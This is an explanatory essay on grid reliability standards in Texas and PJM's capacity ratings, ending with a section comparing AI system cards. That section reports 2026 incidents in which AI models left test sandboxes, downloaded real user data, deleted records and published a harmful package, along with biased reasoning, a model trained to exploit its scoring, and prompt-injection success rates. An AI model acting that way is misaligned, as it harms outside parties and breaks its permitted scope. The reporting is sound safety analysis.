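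In early 2026, 15 commenters responded to the first such list. The summary by ERCOT (2026) shows that several disputes were about the tail. Earlier studies had assumed that the state's winter preparation rule prevents 85% of weather-related outages. ERCOT proposed lowering this percentage for extreme temperatures. Seven of the 12 commenters who answered disagreed, and several pointed to how well plants had run in a storm that January. A few wanted a higher figure, up to 95%. Raising it to 95% would cut the weather-related outages left in the model by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%. ERCOT's proposal is more prudent, because one winter without a blackout is weak evidence of how the same equipment would perform in colder weather.

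ERCOT also proposed giving recent weather years more weight than older ones. Nine of the 11 respondents objected, suggesting either a proper meteorological analysis or a change to the weights of the most extreme years only. ERCOT also shifted some winter storm risk into January, according to *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026), because recent severe storms happened to strike in December and February, which made January look too safe. The correction is sensible, but ERCOT needs it only because the record contains so few severe storms.

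One commenter recommended testing how the results change if fuel supplies fail together in extreme weather. Given the 2021 blackout, this may be the most useful suggestion.

Most commenters accepted the 13,988-megawatt magnitude limit for 2026 but doubted the 2029 limit of 14,509 megawatts, which ERCOT had scaled up in line with expected growth in demand. Some expected the demand forecast to change, and others thought the method understated how much demand operators could rotate. Under this scaling, a higher demand forecast makes simulated shortages more likely but also relaxes the limit on their depth. That is reasonable only if operators can rotate the new demand as easily as the old, which is far from certain when much of the growth comes from data centres.

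### A demand forecast that few believed

The demand forecast caused the longest delay. In April 2026 ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 megawatts by 2032, more than four times the grid's record demand of 85,508 megawatts. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in the same announcement that the company expected less growth than this. New state requirements had required ERCOT to use what transmission and distribution companies reported about large customers, many of which may never build what they have planned. A month earlier, 14 public commenters had supported using the forecast from this new process, even if it delayed the assessment.

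ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to lower the number. One was to discount the reported demand based on how many earlier projects had connected on schedule. The other was to use Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies large connection requests together and separates mature projects from speculative ones. About 450,000 megawatts of requests were in the queue, and ERCOT expected a little over 100,000 to qualify.

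On 18 June the commission chose Batch Zero, which ERCOT and the commission's staff had recommended. ERCOT (2026) warned that the new forecast would not be ready until mid-August, which would delay the reliability assessment. The following month, Hanson, Lackey and Warnken (2026) reported in *July 2026 Update to WMS* that ERCOT would work with the commission's staff on a new schedule and a revised list of assumptions. ERCOT also proposed running the assessment with higher demand scenarios that included projects still under study.

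On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on all new data centre connections to the ERCOT grid, and BNEF analysts estimated that the accompanying audit could delay 49,800 megawatts of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Later that month officials said the pause could affect both the forecast and the reliability assessment, which was still to come (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). ERCOT had originally expected the assessment process to take all of 2026.

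The standard may require Texas to hold larger reserves. Hanson and colleagues reported that ERCOT had given NERC provisional target reserve margins of 22% for summer and 20% for winter, based on a trial assessment of 2026, up from a previous target of 13.75%. At the record demand of 85,508 megawatts, raising the target from 13.75% to 22% would add about 7,000 megawatts of reserves. These targets do not show whether the grid meets the standard. ERCOT had also changed how it models storms and outages, so the new criteria may account for only part of the increase.

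### What large customers wanted instead

The main objection to the standard's design came from Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (2023), a group of heavy electricity users who would pay for the standard. The group told the commission that a standard without an economic basis would be "plucked out of thin air". It particularly disliked a limit on frequency alone, which would allow one blackout on the scale of 2021 every decade but not two ten-minute outages affecting ten customers.

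The group wanted the commission to start from expected unserved energy (EUE) at different levels of reserves. Planners would estimate the cost of outages by multiplying this energy by the value of lost load, which is the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. They would add reserves until the next addition cost more than the outages it prevented. The group accepted that after 2021 the commission might reasonably choose something more cautious.

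The commission later set the value of lost load at $35,000 per megawatt-hour, following a customer survey. At that price, the unserved energy of 2021 was worth about $35 billion. If such a blackout came once a century, preventing it would be worth about $350 million a year, and the industrial group's method would rule out any remedy that cost more. That limit depends on the $35,000 value, and the group itself pointed out that customers may value electricity more in extreme weather and as an outage goes on. The 2021 blackout was a long outage in extreme weather.

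The industrial consumers also opposed separate criteria for regions and seasons. They argued that regional limits would reward companies that already owned plants in congested areas, and that building power lines was the better remedy. They considered seasonal criteria unnecessary because a grid that could meet its hardest hour could meet all the easier ones. The seasonal argument assumes that plants are equally dependable all year, but they were less dependable in February 2021.

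The final rule has no regional or seasonal criteria, and it keeps the one-in-ten limit that the group wanted to abandon. Its duration and magnitude criteria directly address the group's example of a huge blackout that meets the one-in-ten limit. ERCOT has published a similar justification for using several criteria, adding that separate criteria help identify the right remedy for each kind of shortage. ERCOT must also report EUE, although the rule sets no limit on it.

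If the grid misses any criterion, ERCOT must propose changes to the electricity market and estimate their cost. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, and the commission then decides whether any change is necessary. This process lets the industrial consumers argue that a remedy is too expensive, but it doesn't address their complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, because the rule contains no calculation to justify 12 hours or 1%.

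The group's comments also said that Texas had never had a shortage for lack of power plants since the state deregulated its market. The group attributed every shortage to extreme weather and failed plants, and called them "a performance issue not a resource adequacy issue". This is true if planners count the plants that exist, but the blackout was a supply shortage if they count what those plants can deliver in a freeze. The choice affects which failures a reliability standard can cover. An AI developer could similarly blame a failure on unusual conditions instead of the model, but users would be no better off.

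The claim is more persuasive as advice about remedies. New gas plants that depend on the same wells would add little when those wells freeze, and preparing existing plants for cold might help more.

### Did preparation work in 2026?

Since 2021, regulators have introduced cold-weather standards for power plants, which Winter Storms Fern and Gianna tested in early 2026. FERC and NERC reviewed the storms and found no significant disruption to electricity or gas supplies. FERC credited better preparation and the new standards, among other things.

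According to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), Texas had no systemwide outages during the storm, and ERCOT did not need to ask customers to save power or declare an energy emergency. Demand peaked at 75,572 megawatts on 26 January, 8% above the record set as the grid began to fail in 2021. Operators managed one local transmission emergency without rotating outages.

It is harder to tell whether plants have become less likely to fail together. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reported a large improvement. In its announcement, FERC more cautiously described the outages as "comparable in magnitude" to those of January 2025 and better than in earlier storms. FERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* put peak outages at 71,022 megawatts in January 2025, when no customers were cut off to balance the grid, and unavailable capacity at 61,305 megawatts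 in February 2021. Power Magazine gives 90,500 megawatts for the December 2022 storm.

By these figures fewer megawatts failed in 2021 than in 2025, although 2021 had by far the worse blackout. The storms covered different areas, and in 2021 much of the damage fell on Texas, which has few connections to neighbouring grids. A total in megawatts is therefore a poor measure of reliability without the size of the grid and the number of plants that faced the cold.

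Outage rates are more informative, and they varied widely by region in 2026. Goggin (2026) testified that 25% of gas capacity in SPP, the grid of the central plains, was out of service at the peak of Winter Storm Fern. The rate was 12% in PJM and 7% in MISO, which covers much of the Midwest. SPP's loss of so much capacity at once suggests that correlated failure remains a problem there.

The winter before gives another reason for doubt. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that forced outages in winter 2024–25 were consistent with historical performance. If that winter was ordinary and outages in 2026 were comparable, the standards may not have changed much yet. But most winter days are unremarkable, so a whole season's record could hide an improvement on the coldest ones. MRO's *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather* notes that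 outages during one storm in January 2024 were triple the seasonal average.

Other things besides preparation helped in 2026. The US energy secretary issued emergency orders that made more generation available, and grid operators started plants early and sent power between regions. In PJM, temperatures in late January were higher than forecast, and closed schools and offices reduced demand, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). PJM still called it the worst sustained cold since the 1990s. Texas also had a large fleet of batteries, most of it built after 2021, which delivered as much as 10,211 megawatts in May 2026.

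Comparing the same plants at the same temperatures before and after the standards took effect would separate the effect of better preparation from the effects of easier conditions and outside help. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the 2026 review is good evidence that the system as a whole performed better but only weak evidence that correlated outages have fallen.

NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that the challenges of early 2026 had brought the system "close to the edge". In November 2026 NERC reported that most generators had prepared for extreme cold but that serious winter risks remained (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*). None of the three Texas criteria would measure such a near miss, because a storm that leaves 20 megawatts to spare and one that leaves 20,000 both count as no shortage. To learn from real winters, engineers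 have to record how close the grid came to running out of power.

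## Capacity accreditation: rating power plants by what they deliver in shortages

Planners use capacity accreditation to determine how much each power plant helps a grid meet its reliability standard. They credit a plant with the capacity it contributes when shortages are likely. Where owners sell capacity as well as electricity, a plant's credit affects how much its owner earns. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves more than 67 million people across 13 states and the District of Columbia (PJM, 2026), and runs auctions in which owners commit capacity for a future year. For the auctions to work, a megawatt of credit has to be worth the same to the grid whether it comes from a solar farm or a reactor.

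### Add a plant, then add demand

PJM rates plants by their effective load carrying capability (ELCC). To work it out, a planner first simulates the grid and records its risk. Adding the plant lowers the risk, so the planner then raises demand by the same amount in every hour until the risk is back where it started. That increase in demand is the ELCC, which the planner divides by the plant's nameplate capacity to get its credit. In simplified form, Zhang and colleagues define it like this:

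M(x + Δ × A, L + c) = M(x, L)

credit = c ÷ Δ

Here M is the chosen measure of risk, x and L are hourly supply and demand, Δ is the new plant's nameplate capacity, A is the share of it available in each hour, and c is the added demand.

An invented grid has 1,000 megawatts of supply that never breaks down. On its worst day, demand reaches 1,100 megawatts for an hour at 3 p.m. and 1,060 for an hour at 7 p.m., and is far lower the rest of the time. Customers go without 100 + 60 = 160 megawatt-hours. A developer then builds a 200-megawatt solar farm that produces 160 megawatts at 3 p.m. and 20 at 7 p.m. The afternoon shortage disappears and the evening one shrinks to 40 megawatt-hours. The planner has to raise demand by 90 megawatts to bring unserved energy back to 160 megawatt-hours, with 30 in the afternoon and 130 in the evening. The farm's credit is 90 ÷ 200, or 45%.

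Identical farms that arrive later earn less:

| Solar farms on the grid | Extra demand it can carry | Credit of the newest farm | Average credit of all farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 MW | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 140 MW | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 160 MW | 10% | 27% |

Most of the second farm's afternoon output is surplus. All of the third farm's afternoon output is surplus, so only its evening output of 20 megawatts counts. Likewise, a second AI reviewer would earn little credit if it missed the same errors as the first.

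The last two columns show two ways of paying for capacity. Average credit divides the whole group's contribution among its members, so each of the three farms would get 27%. Marginal credit gives every farm, regardless of age, what the next small addition would contribute, which is 10%. If any one farm closed, the grid could carry just 20 megawatts less demand, the same amount that each farm is credited with under this method. The owner of the oldest farm might still find this unfair, since the three farms together carry 160 megawatts and receive credit for only 60. But a developer who received 27% for a fourth farm would be selling 53 megawatts of credit for a plant that adds 20.

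PJM introduced marginal credit with its auction for 2025/26. PJM executive Bresler (2024) defended it in a presentation, *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results*, as a more accurate picture of what individual resources contribute. The low credits don't by themselves make PJM buy too much capacity, because PJM measures its requirement in the same risky hours. *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review PJM commissioned from the consultancy E3, puts the requirement for 2027/28 at 152,036 megawatts of credited capacity, only 92.6% of forecast peak demand.

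In practice PJM takes a shortcut. It scales demand until the simulated grid has a loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) of 0.1 days a year. Then it adds a small amount of one class of resource and notes how far expected unserved energy (EUE) falls, and does the same with imaginary "perfect" capacity that is always available:

class rating = fall in EUE from the resource ÷ fall in EUE from perfect capacity

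Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small additions, this ratio equals the ELCC based on EUE. The ratio is also easier to interpret. A megawatt of perfectly reliable capacity prevents one megawatt-hour of unmet demand in every hour of shortage, so on a grid without storage, a resource's rating is the average share of its capacity that it delivers in those hours. The first solar farm's 45% rating is the average of the 80% it delivers in the afternoon and the 10% it delivers in the evening.

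Batteries complicate this, because power supplied in one hour can prevent a shortage later. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) gives the example of a cold spell that drains the batteries on its first day. If demand stays high overnight, they are still empty on the second day. A little extra supply between 2 and 5 a.m. would let them recharge, so those hours count towards a plant's rating even though nobody loses power then.

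### The ratings, and why gas lost credit

The table compares PJM's latest ratings, from *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, with its earlier ones. The ratings for 2025/2026 and 2028/2029 come from *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, and those for the two years in between come from a study by PJM (2025). Each year runs from June to May.

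| Class | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar (tracking the sun) | 14% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 41% | 41% | 34% | 37% |
| 4-hour battery | 59% | 50% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| 10-hour battery | 78% | 72% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Gas combustion turbine | 62% | 60% | 61% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas combustion turbine, dual fuel | 79% | 78% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
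| Gas combined cycle | 79% | 74% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| Nuclear | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Demand response | 76% | 69% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Solar rates poorly because most of the simulated shortage risk falls in winter, mainly on cold mornings and evenings. Ming and colleagues put winter's share at 87%. Four-hour batteries run out in long winter shortages. Demand response, in which customers agree to use less power when PJM asks, now rates almost as highly as nuclear.

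Power Magazine expected many gas plant owners to lose credit under PJM's new method, which is surprising because people usually think of gas plants as dependable. PJM had previously discounted a gas plant by its average outage rate, so a plant that broke down for three days in a year lost 0.8 percentage points of credit, whether those days fell in a mild April or during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

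In the invented ten-plant grid, each plant is out on 10% of days, so the old method would credit it with 90%. But most of the grid's shortages fall on cold days, when every plant has a 50% chance of being out. A small extra plant of the same kind would get a marginal credit of only about 57%, the share of shortage days on which it would be available.

PJM's model includes such failures because it reuses real ones. For each simulated day, it picks a past day with similar temperature and humidity and applies that day's outages for every kind of plant. Gas plants that failed together in Elliott therefore fail together in the simulation, at a time of high demand. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2027/2028 through 2035/2036* traces 23.1% of the simulated shortage hours in 2027/28 to the outages of 24 December 2022, during Elliott, and 35.1% to those of 7 January 2014, during an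 earlier polar vortex.

Dual-fuel turbines, which can burn oil when gas runs short, rate 17 points above turbines that burn only gas. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a gap that wide suggests fuel supply is a large part of the problem, as it was in the Texas blackout.

### What a rating is worth

An owner's capacity payment is the plant's credited capacity multiplied by the auction price. The price for 2028/29 was $325 per megawatt-day, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. At that price, 100 megawatts of nuclear capacity would earn about $11.4 million a year, 100 megawatts of gas turbine about $7.9 million, and 100 megawatts of solar about $1.2 million. If the gas turbine had the 2029/30 rating of 59% instead of 67%, its owner would earn about $950,000 less a year.

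When shortages threaten, PJM can also declare a performance assessment, in which every plant must deliver its committed capacity or its owner pays a penalty. A higher rating therefore lets an owner sell more capacity but also requires the plant to deliver more. According to Power Magazine, most plants must now prove their capacity in both summer and winter tests. These rules discourage owners from relying on inflated ratings, but owners pay only after a plant has failed, and the penalty must be large enough to influence them even though such an event may come only once in several years.

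A change in a resource's rating can also change how much it is paid, even when the equipment stays the same. PJM (2025) reported that the demand response it bought rose from 5,531 to 7,299 megawatts between two auctions, although customers had offered about the same amount. This 32% increase is almost exactly what the rise in the rating from 69% to 92% would produce.

### Ratings that move while the plants stay the same

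That 23-point rise happened because PJM stopped assuming that demand response contributed nothing outside a fixed window of hours. The same change lifted four-hour batteries by eight points, which shows that resources can raise each other's value as well as lower it. The model uses demand response before batteries, so with demand response available around the clock, batteries had more charge left when the shortage came.

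Other changes are harder to justify to an owner because they revise ratings for the same delivery year. An early version of PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* gave gas turbines 68% and four-hour batteries 57%. The later version, which PJM applied to the auction, gave them 60% and 50%, and PJM's *Final ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Delivery Year* gave them 63% and 54%.

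The eight-point drop for gas turbines between 2028/29 and 2029/30 is more informative because PJM added no new weather or outage data and changed none of its procedures, according to PJM's *Update on Inputs for Upcoming FPR/ELCC Run for 29/30 BRA* (2026). Both sets of ratings used the same demand forecast, but the later set used the forecast's figures for 2029/30, which have more extreme winter peaks than those for 2028/29. That change alone raised winter's share of the shortage hours by 8.3 percentage points. The membership of the gas classes had also changed, and reclassification can matter a good deal. In an earlier round, PJM (2025) found that moving about 3,800 megawatts between gas classes lowered the combined-cycle rating by one to two points.

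Defenders can reply that a plant's rating should change when the grid changes. If winter risk grows, a resource that fails in winter is worth less, and a fixed rating would conceal this. That justifies rating changes caused by shifts in demand or in the fleet. It is a weaker justification for reclassification, which changes a plant's rating without changing what the plant would contribute in a shortage.

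Investors need to know ratings years ahead, and PJM publishes non-binding projections. In PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*, the rating for four-hour batteries falls from 57% to 42% in one year and to 19% by 2042/43. PJM attributes this mainly to longer winter shortages. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some decline. Zachary, Wilson and Dent (2019) showed in *The integration of variable generation and storage into electricity capacity markets* that additional storage earns less credit on a system that already has a lot of it, because the flexibility it offers is no longer scarce.

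Wind's rating is projected to fall from 37% to 18% because the fleet gains wind farms. The wind blew well on 7 January 2014 but not on 8 January. As wind farms are added, days like 7 January stop causing shortages in the simulation, and days like 8 January cause more of them. The rating for gas turbines is projected to rise to 71%, even if no turbine improves, because gas plants happened to perform slightly better on the days that come to cause most of the shortages.

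### Seven cold days

All of these figures depend on a small number of bad days. PJM simulates 40,300 years by combining 31 years of weather, 13 calendar shifts and 100 draws of plant performance. But the plant performance record that Ming and colleagues examined covered only 12 years, and its coldest temperature band contained seven days. They list only six episodes of real scarcity at PJM since 1994, and report no power cuts caused by a lack of supply in recent decades.

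Ming and colleagues consider seven days enough and report that LOLE stays within 0.002 of its 0.1 target across the 100 draws. This small variation shows that PJM has run enough simulations, but the seven days may still not be typical of severe cold, a problem shared by other short weather records.

The review also found errors that understate shortages and errors that overstate them. PJM shifts each year's weather by up to six days either way, so that a cold snap that fell on a Sunday can also fall on a busy Monday. But it shifts only the demand, not the matching plant outages, so it can combine a freezing day's demand with a mild day's outages. The unshifted version has more than twice as many shortages as the average of all 13 versions. When PJM tested a correction, the required reserve margin rose by 3.3% and most classes lost credit. The model also caps gas and other thermal plants at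 their summer capability all year, although turbines can produce more in cold air. Removing the cap in a test cut winter unserved energy by a third.

PJM had studied both corrections as part of a package of changes. In August 2025 its members voted on several packages, but none won the required two-thirds majority, according to PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (2025). Every change to the method moves money from some owners to others, so technical merit alone was unlikely to decide the vote.

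Two further simplifications favour batteries. The model draws each day's plant performance separately, so it produces too few of the long spells of poor performance that would drain batteries. It also assumes that a constant share of batteries is out of order, so it never simulates a day when many fail at once. Ming and colleagues expect both simplifications to matter more as PJM adds storage.

The record is also slow to reflect improvements. A plant whose owner has since protected it against the cold still belongs to a class whose record counts the failures of 2014 and 2022 at full weight. The outage data behind the latest ratings end in May 2025, before the storms of early 2026. Ming and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of old events as plants go through new ones in similar weather. This is better than assuming that the improvements work, which would replace evidence with judgement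 in the conditions where evidence is scarcest.

### Good and bad plants in one class

A class rating is an average, so PJM adjusts it for each plant:

credited capacity = plant capacity × class rating × performance factor

The factor depends on how available the plant was during the risky hours of past days in the relevant temperature bands, and PJM scales it so that the class average is 1. The grid had no trouble on many of those days. A cold, sunny day counts alongside a cold, cloudy one, though a shortage is much more likely on the cloudy day. Ming and colleagues found that the adjustment pulls plants towards the class average, so the best plants receive less credit than their record would justify and the worst receive more. An owner who makes a plant more dependable therefore receives only part of the benefit.

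They defend this by arguing that a plant's own record is noisy. With so few critical hours, whether a plant ran or broke down on Christmas Eve 2022 may have been luck. They judge the adjusted ratings to be close to what a separate calculation for each plant would give, though they compared only a limited number of plants. PJM itself accepts that averaging has limits. For 2029/30 it set no class rating for dual-fuel combined-cycle plants, because the class had very few members and their past performance in risky hours differed too widely.

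Some critics, including the market's independent monitor, have also called the model a "black box" because outsiders can't see where the ratings come from. Ming and colleagues answer that PJM's documentation, at more than 70 pages, exceeds anything they know of for a comparable model. But they still advise PJM to publish demand and plant availability for every critical hour, including those that matter only because they let batteries recharge. Plant owners could then check their ratings directly.

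### Two adequate fleets and an inadequate blend

Planners also use these measures to search for the cheapest fleet that is reliable enough. Many search methods assume that the acceptable fleets form a convex set, so that any blend of two acceptable fleets is also acceptable. *On the Convexity of Common Resource Adequacy and Capacity Accreditation Metrics* (Stephen, 2026) proves that this holds for only some of these measures.

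Stephen's counterexample is a system with only two hours. Demand is 0.5 megawatts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Resource Y works only in the first hour and resource X only in the second. Suppose the standard allows one hour of shortage:

| Fleet | Shortage in hour 1 | Shortage in hour 2 | Hours short | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MW of X | 0.5 MW | 0 | 1 | 0.5 MWh |
| 0.5 MW of Y | 0 | 1.5 MW | 1 | 1.5 MWh |
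| Half of each fleet | 0.25 MW | 0.75 MW | 2 | 1.0 MWh |

The first two fleets pass, but the blend fails because it spreads the shortage over both hours, even though its unserved energy is no worse than the average of the other two. LOLE can produce this result because it counts periods of shortage, and an ELCC calculated from LOLE has the same problem. In the same system, one megawatt of either X or Y can carry a constant demand of one megawatt within the limit, but half a megawatt of each can carry only half a megawatt. Stephen proved that EUE, and ELCC calculated from EUE, avoid the problem if operators use storage and other flexible resources to minimise the shortage.

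For a planner, the danger is mainly paying too much, because a search that wrongly assumes convexity can reject fleets that would have met the standard, including the cheapest. Stephen concludes that existing studies based on LOLE need some other proof that the fleet they found is the least-cost one, but does not conclude that the studies are wrong. It is unknown how often the problem changes a real plan, and a two-hour example cannot show this.

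PJM is partly protected because it calculates credit from EUE. But it still sets the total requirement by LOLE. Its model also uses batteries in a fixed order, longest-duration first, which Ming and colleagues say is not always best. Stephen's guarantee therefore does not necessarily apply to PJM's ratings.

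## What AI companies' safety reports disclose, and the 2026 agent incidents

The owner of a gas turbine can look up how PJM rated it and which cold days lowered the rating. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has more than 250 pages. But the figures in system cards and related safety reports take many forms, so a reader who wants to know how a model behaves in bad conditions must work out what each one measures.

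A failure rate can depend on which product was tested, even when two products share a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos, which organisations can apply to use, has looser ones. Developers also switch safeguards off for some tests, so a failure rate may describe a system that no customer uses.

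### Eight safety results

Anthropic has a fairly clear convention for reporting capabilities. Unless the June card notes otherwise, its coding scores are averages over five trials at maximum effort (Digital Applied, 2026). On one coding benchmark, the score rises from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, so the reported score resembles a power plant's nameplate capacity, which is its maximum rated output.

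Safety results are less uniform. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two results from the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered outside systems, along with several new tests. OpenAI gave one figure when it announced GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

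| Result | Runs or people | How combined | Uncertainty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2: participants who said a task was impossible in 16 hours without it, 13 and 14 | 16 in each of two scenarios | Share | Raw counts | Biology risk exercise |
| Mythos 5.2: highest feasibility score of any report so far, 3 out of 10 | — | Maximum | — | Same exercise |
| Mythos 5: runs with a severely harmful action, 82% | 150 | Mean | Error bars | Simulated hacking exercise whose only solution was out of bounds |
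| Mythos 5.1: runs with an attempted sandbox escape, 0% | — | Mean | Error bars | Simulated coding tasks that the model could not finish inside the sandbox |
| Mythos 5.1: biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, mean 1.6 | 60 (12 scenarios, five times each) | Mean, median and all scores | Full distribution | Simulated stress tests |
| Mythos 5: mild biased reasoning late in training, 2.0% of episodes | — | Mean | Error bars | Real training |
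| GPT-6 Astra: exceeding its permitted scope, 0% | — | Mean | — | Hard or impossible tasks, production safeguards off |
| Mythos 5: runs with unsanctioned actions, 9 | 43 | Share | Raw counts | AISI hacking exercise with real internet access, safeguards off |

A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, and biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to justify an action. A dash means the figure comes with no such information.

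Seven of the eight results are averages, since a share is the mean of yes-or-no outcomes. The highest feasibility score is a tail measure, but a maximum tends to rise as people submit more reports, so it means little without the number of reports.

The 82% figure is the average of a fairly strict count, in which a run failed if it contained at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another party's system. As with loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), a run with one brief failure counts the same as a run with a long series of them.

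The biased-reasoning result is the most informative, because Anthropic plotted every score. Mythos 5.1 had a median of 1, the best possible, with a few high outliers. Such outliers matter because, in a hypothetical test where 56 runs score 1 and four score 10, the median is 1 and the mean is 1.6, but the worst 5% of runs average 10. That worst 5% is only three runs, though, so a developer would need a much larger test to report this average, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

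The number of runs matters most when the result is zero. If a model never fails in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. In another of Anthropic's tests, none of eight production models attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A ninth model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, attacked it in 38% of runs, with error bars from about 26% to 52%. If those error bars are a 95% interval, they imply about 50 runs. If each of the other eight models also had about 50 runs, zero attacks would make a true rate above 6% unlikely but would not rule out a rate of 3%.

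Repetition matters too. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, a method called prompt injection, and can try it many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The success rate after k attempts is therefore closer to a tail measure than the average rate per attempt, provided the developer states k. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker resistance to prompt injection among Mythos 5's safety regressions. It also cites AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. That ratio could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10%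 to 70%.

### Four incidents during testing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's real systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. The incidents involved Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

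All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could search. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. In at least three of the incidents, the model had failed to reach or break into its intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

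The models then treated real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then entered a security company's database.

These failures resemble the invented grid's cold day more than a random breakdown, because the same outside company built all four exercises and several protections were missing at once. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

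Anthropic tested how much such conditions matter by replaying the Opus 4.7 run from key points with small changes to the text in front of the model:

| Text added to the replay | Replays in which the model acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A stronger prohibition from the user | 0% |

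In most of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. The experiment resembles the stress tests Stenclik recommends for grids. A single failure rate for Opus 4.7 would depend on how many of the test's systems carried a warning, just as a gas plant's average outage rate depends on how many cold days are in the record.

Replays also changed Anthropic's view of the internal research model. In July the company noted with "cautious optimism" that this model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may have been luck, which a single run could not have shown.

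The company also revised its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

### Rates from one in 69 million to four in five

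The incidents produce very different failure rates depending on the denominator:

| What the rate covers | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, September | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 with deliberate internet access | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
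| Anthropic's simulated replication with Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

The rows cover different models and use different definitions of harm, so they are not four estimates of one quantity. Still, much of the gap comes from how often the dangerous conditions were present. The 481 million transcripts include many non-cybersecurity tests and training episodes that gave most models no reason or opportunity to attack anything. Adding a billion more harmless transcripts would lower the rate without making any model safer.

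For a condition that causes nearly all the failures, the overall rate is roughly

overall failure rate = share of tasks with the condition × failure rate under the condition

If one task in 10,000 involved an impossible request or unclear permission, and a model failed in 33% of those cases, about one task in 30,000 would go wrong. Anthropic's replication estimates the failure rate in such cases, but the company says it does not know how often they arise in real use.

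The most useful denominator for the incidents would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach. In July Anthropic reported that a model had attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise, but not how many times it had run that exercise. Four out of four would suggest a near-certain failure, and four out of 400 a rare one. Because the four runs shared a target and a model, they are closer to one event repeated four times than to four independent pieces of evidence.

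The numerators may be incomplete too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January run of the early Opus 4.6. Its second search checked all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity, but this leaves milder ones uncounted. As of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

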